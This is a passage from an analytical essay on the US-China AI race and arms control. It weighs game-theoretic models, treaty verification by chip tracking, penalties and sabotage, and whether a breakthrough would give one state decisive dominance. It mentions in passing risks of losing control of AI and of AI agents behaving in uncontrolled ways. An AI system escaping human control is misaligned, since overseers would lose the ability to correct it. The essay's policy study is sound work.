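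A more serious weakness is that p is the same for a lone builder as for two racing ones. A state whose rival has really paused can take its time. Suppose that a race carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe but a lone, careful project carries only 5 per cent. Cheating on a pausing rival is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and restraint is no longer stable. The cheated side would get −14 if it continued to pause and −18 if it joined the race, which makes the game Chicken. Restraint is therefore stable only if the danger from a lone project exceeds the threshold. That danger might still be high, since a state that cheats in secret has reason to hurry before its rival finds out.

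The essay cites public estimates of the chance of disaster from the heads of leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. These figures suggest that some of the people building the technology think the threshold may have been crossed, at least if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments sign treaties, and their estimates may be much lower.

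### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from assumptions that advocates of racing already make. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and states mainly want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, racing is dangerous for three reasons:

- A rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to fail may attack the project, for example by striking data centres, before it is finished.
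- AI would have to improve very quickly to give one state a decisive advantage, and quick improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.
- Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country as well as others, which would threaten a democracy even if it won.

They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt.

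The essay's argument is strongest against the claim that the United States must race purely in self-defence. A state that wants only security gains nothing by building superintelligence if its rival is certain not to. This gain, which the essay calls W, is then zero, so any chance of catastrophe is enough to make restraint stable. A state that also wants to dominate others would gain from building it, so restraint is stable for that state only if the chance of catastrophe is above some threshold greater than zero.

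Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about how little trust the states would need. Under the payoffs they use to illustrate the trust dilemma (R=10, T=2, P=1 and S=0), a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But they also say that a state concerned with survival would count being at a rival's mercy among the worst outcomes, along with extinction. If those two outcomes are equally bad and winning brings only safety, a state that faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it races should hold back only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will. If the dangers of war and upheaval at home raised the total chance of catastrophe to 50 per cent, it would need to be only 33 per cent sure.

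A state that cares only about survival might still race. In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be just as disastrous. The United States therefore builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent would change its choice.

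The danger to democracy may also matter less in practice than in their argument. A leader who expected to control superintelligence might welcome the power it brought, even if the country's constitution did not survive. Restraint would then benefit the state as a whole but not the person deciding for it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T=4, R=3, P=2 and S=0, and then revise them. They first lower P to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely. These include loss of control, misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma after this change.

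Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower T from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. T now equals R, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This second change makes less difference than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. With it, a state that races does as well as a careful one if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Restraint is equally good only if the state is certain that its rival will hold back. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, and add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, they should make the payoffs from racing lower still, and the game could become a Stag Hunt.

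Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better argument, which their tables leave out. When a state races, it convinces its rival that it has to race too. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back if the state races. With the original payoffs, the state should hold back only if doing so raises that chance to at least 80 per cent. This threshold falls to 53 per cent after the first revision of the payoffs and to 47 per cent after the second. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

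They thought in 2025 that no real race had begun. Governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. Under those conditions, announcing that a race was under way could have helped start one.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that fear of AI would not lead to a treaty. He reasoned that a government that took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good.

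In the model from Abraham and colleagues, this means that the prize, A − B, grows along with the danger, c. With x at 0.25, the race remains a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as c is less than a quarter of A − B, whether the prize is 8 or 8,000. Convincing a government that AI will be extremely powerful therefore does not by itself move it towards restraint. Aschenbrenner agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the power of superintelligence but disagrees with them about how the danger compares with the prize, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

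Supporters of racing can also argue that restraint delays the benefits of AGI. In the models above, AGI is equally valuable whenever it arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that it could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and slow ageing, and that some AI safety research may require more capable systems to study. If each country loses d because these benefits arrive later, its gain from cooperation is c − d instead of c. A government that believes d is greater than c is in Deadlock. Katzke and Futerman would limit this loss by restricting only superintelligence, so that companies could keep developing AI for medicine and other civilian uses.

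Leadership can also be worth a small risk of catastrophe if losing is not very harmful. If, in the essay's model, winning is worth 10, a rival's victory −2 and a catastrophe −90, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 4 per cent.

A country that is behind has a different objection, that an agreement could lock it into second place. Its gain from cooperation is c plus (A − B) times the agreement's effect on its chance of coming first. If A − B is 8, the results are as follows.

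| Change in a country's chance of coming first | Gain from cooperation if c is 1 | Gain from cooperation if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 20 percentage points | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Down 20 percentage points | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Down 40 percentage points | −2.2 | −0.2 |

When c is 1, an agreement under which the follower loses 20 points leaves it in Deadlock, even though the leader gains 2.6. When c is 3, both countries gain from the same agreement. The same calculation applies to the leader if it expects its larger supply of computer chips to help it more in a race than under an agreement.

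The two rivals could reduce the problem by agreeing to share the benefits of AGI. If this cut A − B from 8 to 4, a loss of 20 percentage points would lower the follower's expected payoff by 0.8 instead of 1.6, and the temptation to accelerate alone would fall by half. But the winner would have to keep its promise after winning.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

At first, each government treated calls for restraint as a trick to help the other. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators saw the talks the same way, believing that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was getting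 ahead.

Suspicion of this kind makes restraint look less valuable to both sides. If each government believes an agreement would lower its chance of coming first from 50 to 40 per cent, it subtracts 0.8 from its expected gain. They can't both be right, because one side's chance can fall only if the other's rises.

The two governments nevertheless reached a modest agreement during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised a channel for contacting each other about incidents. Their official statements are almost the same, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two of the shared risks, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026): AI agents that behave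 in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

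Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

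The two presidents describe AI differently. Before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI development should always remain under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any international regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements" that needed watching.

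Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to a Xinhua account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi had also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in an earlier speech, though it says the remark is hard to interpret. These statements suggest that Xi sees some danger in the technology, but they do not show how large Beijing would consider c to be.

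If the governments mean what they say, the United States sees little to gain from slowing down, and China may see more. But China also has a selfish reason to praise restraint, because a slower pace would give it time to catch up in chips. Xi's published remarks call for human control and the prevention of misuse, not for a limit on how capable AI may become. Trump may reject limits because he thinks the danger is small, because he expects China to cheat, or because he wants better terms. A detailed offer that included strong inspection would help to distinguish these motives, but neither government has publicly made one.

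Nothing the two countries have agreed so far requires either to slow down. An incident channel can stop an accident from turning into a crisis while both keep racing. In the model from Abraham and colleagues, measures like this lower c, which makes a race less dangerous but also reduces the gain from avoiding one. If better communication cut c from 3 to 1.5, the game would change from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Exchanging test results could have the opposite effect if the results persuaded both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought.

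The United States has meanwhile tried to extend its lead. In November it introduced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected such rentals to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China said the limits broke an understanding between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But a few days later it extended its suspension of export curbs on minerals that American manufacturers need, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported.

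China's mild response suggests that it values the wider relationship, which could give the two governments something to trade when they meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December. More access to chips would make restraint more attractive to China by reducing its fear of being locked into second place, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead in exchange. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent has argued that American laboratories need to keep that lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Washington would therefore make this trade only if it thought that racing was more dangerous than a stronger China.

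## Detecting and punishing a breach of an AI agreement

Inspectors of an AI agreement would mostly track computer chips. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together, and only a few factories in the world can make those chips. The United States and China could therefore check how many of these chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for. Research is harder to check, because a better training method may start as an idea shared by a few people.

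### What inspectors could check

Governments could begin counting chips almost at once, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors would visit data centres, record the chips there and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Later, chips might report their own location, using the time a signal takes to reach servers in known places. Engineers would first have to make the chips much more resistant to tampering.

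It is harder to tell whether chips are training a large new model or only running an existing one. Operators could keep a log of the chips' work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work in a data centre that both governments trust, though none exists yet. Inspectors could also insist on slow connections between groups of chips. These would carry a model's answers to its users but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model. Scher and Thiergart find this method promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code.

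| What to check | What governments could do soon | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them in factories and data centres | Chips that securely report their location |
| Large training runs | Inspect sites and slow the connections between chips | A jointly trusted data centre, and secure processors that report a chip's work |
| Finished models | Test them with the developer's help | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, and better tests |
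| Research | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | A jointly trusted AI system that could examine secret work and reveal only violations |

Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to take years to develop, but note that physical access can often substitute for them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that governments could verify the use of data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

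The most ambitious device would be a small secure processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It would report what the chip had done or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Each rival would suspect a device designed by the other, so Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how both could trust it. The two governments could design it together and justify every choice to each other, or each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results.

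Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Examining one in 200 would raise the chance to 99 per cent.

### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that rivals would accept inspections thorough enough to control AI. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they compared weapon technologies by how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely each technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more to find a breach, and if the technology is also widespread, what they see exposes other secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and it is the worst case of the trade-off between transparency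 and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's army, but an inspector of AI models might need to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using them, which could reveal military weaknesses and industrial secrets. AI may also make other technologies harder to inspect. An army could retrain a civilian drone network for war in hours, and a warship without a crew lacks the living quarters that helped to identify earlier warships. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

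Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to keep military uses of AI recognisable. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack and launching space rockets from open pads, which let anyone tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and companies to create similar differences on purpose. Its members could require military AI to run on separate networks and special hardware, carry a verifiable mark and make decisions that auditors can follow.

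The cartel would punish outsiders and rule-breakers by denying them military AI technology. Companies might join to win government customers, get government help with compliance, or avoid exclusion. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost $600 million a year in sales.

Exclusion from the cartel would put pressure on companies and smaller states, but much less on the United States or China, since the cartel would need both. Auditors would still have to examine military systems, which raises the problem of secrecy again, and marking declared systems would not reveal undeclared ones. The cartel would not slow the development of superintelligence, though it might make later limits easier to verify. Even then, Vaynman and Volpe say cooperation is possible only if a secret lead would be short and its advantages small.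 They also assume that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would not be able to eliminate its rivals.

### What counting chips can and cannot settle

Supporters of verification reply that computing power has properties that algorithms and data lack. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists four: advanced AI requires it, others can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and inspectors can measure it.

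Banning all training runs above a certain size answers half of the dead-zone argument well, because inspectors would not have to tell civilian runs from military ones. The other half, about secrets, still applies. A data centre's records may reveal a company's plans or an army's interests, and the devices meant to report only violations are not ready. Vaynman and Volpe are largely right about limits on how armies use AI. The Oxford report similarly expects severe political difficulties in regulating AI inside weapons and other mobile devices.

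*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

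Governments would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so clusters small enough to go unmonitored would be very slow at forbidden work.

These limits become less effective as training methods improve. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for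 governments to interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But Scher and colleagues admit that small research efforts would be hard to find.

Checking how people use existing models is harder than checking whether they are training new ones. Scher and colleagues judged that this mattered less in August 2025, because models at the time did not seem able to speed up AI research much. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI companies were automating their own jobs first (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The longer governments wait to make an agreement, the more it will have to control the use of models as well as their training.

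That month Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). It would delay superintelligence until 2040 and let the United States and China keep developing AI, but more slowly and in data centres that each could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

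Scher and colleagues object to judging such risks by percentages, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For example, 1.5 per cent of 10 million chips is 150,000. The same chips could give a secret programme a larger advantage under the draft treaty than under Plan A, because competing projects would have stopped. Under Plan A, the programme would have to overtake legal projects that have far more chips and are still improving.

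Plan A would make companies publish their methods so that outsiders could check their safety, while the draft treaty would forbid publishing the most important advances. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might uncover a method so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer mattered. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing. Neither publishing research nor keeping it secret removes this danger, and counting chips offers little protection if the method needs only a few.

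### Penalties under the draft treaty

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China form an Executive Council. A government accused of a breach must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders a special inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council can then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

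The Council acts only by consensus, however, so either member can block a special inspection of its own territory or a finding that it broke the treaty. The two could still act together against a smaller state. Against each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on a clause that lets any party take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence. The Council reviews such an action afterwards, again by consensus.

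The draft forbids a state to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a state that had already broken the treaty might well ignore this. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China and the United States have them. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI infrastructure. The threat of force is therefore much more believable against a small state than between the two main parties.

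The penalties are at least graded. Except in emergencies, governments must try measures such as sanctions before attacking, and they must stop attacking once the danger has passed. But sanctions may take years to hurt, and a state that kept its chips could break out of the agreement much sooner. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accepted that other states would have less time to stop a breach.

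Under the treaty, a state that wants to withdraw openly must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. This prevents easy withdrawal, but it also leaves a state that withdraws openly about as badly off as one caught breaching the treaty, so a government that has changed its mind gains little by announcing it.

### Data centres that a rival can switch off

Plan A tries to make punishment possible without an attack on the rival's territory. It describes the risk that computing power will keep growing while the deal lasts. If the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. He wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, returning both sides roughly to where they started.

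*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the interview, describes two ways to punish a breach. Each government could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in a third country near its rival, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China. The rival could then destroy them without bloodshed and, the authors hope, without starting a world war.

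A switch that destroys a rival's computing power is fast, and the victim would know who had used it. But the victim can retaliate in the same way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, observes that each side can use its switch only if it is willing to lose its own computing power.

Suppose A would lose 4 units if its new data centres were switched off, and 6 units if it ignored a breach by B. A would rather use the switch, so its threat to do so is credible. But A would ignore a smaller breach if that meant losing only 1 unit. A could deter small breaches too if it could switch off a tenth of B's new capacity at a time, because even if B replied in kind, A would lose only 0.4 units.

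Using the switch would also become more damaging over time. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by the mid-2030s, because AI systems do most of the work and fund a dividend for every citizen. Switching off the new data centres would then shut down much of an economy. This penalty would be disproportionate to all but the worst breaches, and a terrible response to a false alarm. According to the critique, the plan also has almost no procedures for making joint decisions, which matters most when the two governments disagree about whether a breach has occurred.

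### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on sabotage instead of a treaty. They expect a state to use cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres to disrupt any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

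Sabotage can be quick if the attacker already has access, and a limited cyberattack is less risky than a missile strike. But Mueller's analysis suggests that sabotage would be an unreliable penalty. He notes that a state which expects its attack to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Secrecy also weakens the attack as a punishment, because engineers may blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, and a government that doesn't know it has been punished has no reason to change its behavior.

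An open attack would make the message clear but invite a response, and Mueller warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one. The United States also has so many data centres and companies that a few limited attacks would not cripple its AI industry. An attacker might have to strike repeatedly, with some risk of escalation each time.

Threatening to answer sabotage with sabotage may not work either. Suppose B is behind in the race and destroys 5 units of A's progress. If B has only 2 units of its own to lose, A can destroy both and B will still have narrowed the gap by 3. A would have to threaten something worse, and B might doubt that A would carry it out. Mueller also considers the opposite case, in which China doesn't want to attack because it expects to learn from American advances and put them to better use.

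Without a treaty, states have no agreed line between permitted and forbidden work. A state that develops AI carefully but quickly may look the same to its rival as one that is trying to dominate the world. If both kinds of state can expect sabotage, the threat gives them more incentive to fall behind than to show restraint. The arrangement also requires each state to leave its data centres vulnerable, though it has good reason to protect them. Mueller points out that a state cannot protect itself and still fully reassure its rival.

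### Would only one side comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no penalty would make the United States and China comply equally. In their view, American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, being behind in chips and models, it would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

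An American company that broke the rules would face an American court even if China never noticed. A Chinese company that broke them with its government's approval would face only foreign penalties, so inspections and the threat of an American response would have to be enough to deter Beijing.

Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew Germany was rearming but lacked the will to enforce the treaty. The case is a serious warning about punishment, but it does not show that detection fails. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record and say that American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. The record is less one-sided, since Moscow eventually remedied the Krasnoyarsk breach and Washington had put shelters over its own silos.

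They call meaningful verification "almost impossible", in a part of the article that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. They point out that a single model can draft a legal brief in the morning and help with a fraudulent email campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. This is a good argument against trying to verify how people use AI, but a much weaker one against limits on large training runs.

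Their own policy also depends on controlling hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and access to data centres abroad. They acknowledge that current controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If stricter enforcement can track these chips without China's help, inspectors with access to Chinese sites should be able to track them better.

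Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls work at factories and ports in friendly countries, while a treaty must also account for the chips that China makes itself. Plan A would address this by putting auditors in the chip factories of both countries, according to Astral Codex Ten. The United States could also write its law so that limits on American companies lapse if China breaks the treaty. Neither measure requires trust in Chinese courts, but the second works only if American leaders are willing to declare a breach.

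The argument that the two sides would comply unequally is strongest against a ban on research. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, but an American researcher can take a complaint to a journalist or a judge more easily than a Chinese researcher can. China would therefore probably learn more about American violations than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. This gap is smaller for limits on large data centres, because inspectors can count chips without relying on whistleblowers.

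Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over essential chip technology has a half-life of five to ten years. During that time, the United States could use its control to hold China back, or to support an agreement by supplying chips and cutting them off after a breach. These uses partly conflict, because a government that already withholds every advanced chip cannot threaten to cut off the supply.

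## Whether an AI breakthrough would end the repeated game

Cutting off a cheater's chip supply or resuming the race punishes the cheater only if it still has something to lose by then. If what it builds in the meantime puts it permanently ahead, the penalty has no effect. Once the chance of such a decisive advantage (v in the earlier calculation) reaches 50 per cent, a state will not keep the agreement, however patient it is.

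### Would the winner be safe from punishment?

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI breakthrough would end the repeated game. He wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a close race because breakout would be too easy. His example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He argues that if AI systems did decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were fast enough.

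He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more could not have overwhelmed the other side. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first state to build a few would gain an enormous advantage.

Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. By the time a state discovered that its rival had broken an agreement, it would be too late to build its own superintelligence. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, the fear that a rival will get there first gives each government a reason to launch a system that is unfinished and unsafe.

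A state cheated by a rival with advanced AI would still have its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to take away its ability to retaliate. To escape retaliation, the rival would need either a first strike that destroyed all the state's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it.

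Suppose the strike depends on 1,000 independent steps, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that they all work is 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent per step, the chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing cities. Real failures would not be independent, and an attacker might survive a few of them, so these figures show only why a leader would find it hard to be confident.

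The defender can also make the problem harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into the country. American missile defence is apparently part of the reason Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated some of this. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. But these would all take time to build, and a rival that saw them coming would start on countermeasures. Fearon's case is therefore strong against a lead of a few months and weaker against a lead of several years, especially if the rival responds slowly. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI system that could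 control the minds of national leaders. Nobody can test either view on systems that don't exist yet.

The two views imply very different values for S, the payoff to a state that keeps the deal while its rival cheats. If S is 0 and the discount factor is 0.8, a state that can start arming again in the next period needs to be at least 14 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If S is −20, it needs to be 78 per cent sure. These thresholds rise to 45 and 95 per cent if one successful breach by the rival leaves the state with S for ever.

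Fearon argues that a state whose rival cheated might lose markets and some disputed territory, but could still use the risk of nuclear war to protect its vital interests. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running risks, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. For example, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny economy.

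The two views also differ on how patient the states must be. If Fearon is right and v is only 5 per cent, a discount factor of 0.53 is enough to sustain restraint, compared with 0.83 when v is 40 per cent.

Fearon's argument doesn't reduce v to zero, because a government that nobody can invade may still think it has lost for good if its rival dominates the world economy. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it expects a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. An agreement could also fail if either government believed Aschenbrenner, even if he is wrong.

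### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues model repeated choices by two countries that don't know which round will be the last. In each round, each country chooses between the baseline and the accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, each country collects a return on its ordinary AI progress, and they choose again. Otherwise AGI arrives and the game ends, with the same payoffs as in their single-play model.

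If both countries follow trigger strategies, restraint holds when

c + [p/(1 − p)] × (R − P) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B) + p × (T − P).

Here T, R and P are the returns in a round without AGI. As before, A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c is the harm that acceleration does to both.

The left side is what a country loses by accelerating first. The country brings on the danger c and gives up R − P in each of the rounds that remain before AGI, which average p/(1 − p) in number. The right side is what the country gains in the one round before its rival reacts. It has a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in that round, and a better return if AGI doesn't.

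The following results use the standard payoffs for the returns, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Average rounds before AGI | Loss from accelerating first | Gain from accelerating first | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | Borderline |
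| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1 + 0.43 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 | No |

Slow detection threatens cooperation more than a bigger prize does. If A − B were 80 instead of 8, p would need to be only about 0.77 to deter cheating, because cheating improves a country's chances for just one round. But if the rival took seven rounds to notice, cheating would be the better choice even with p at 0.9.

The result also depends on the countries gaining more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration until AGI arrives. That is far from obvious, since faster development may give both of them better products. If mutual restraint and mutual acceleration both returned 3 units a round, restraint would fail at every p in this example.

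Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but acknowledge that it could change as knowledge accumulates. If both countries know that p will fall on a certain date from 0.9 to 0.3, a level at which restraint fails, then by backward induction they race from the start. Restraint could survive if they were unsure of the date or thought a race more dangerous. With c at 2 or above, restraint can hold at any p.

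In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) finds that repetition has the opposite effect. The paper starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, and its aim is then to prevent that spread.

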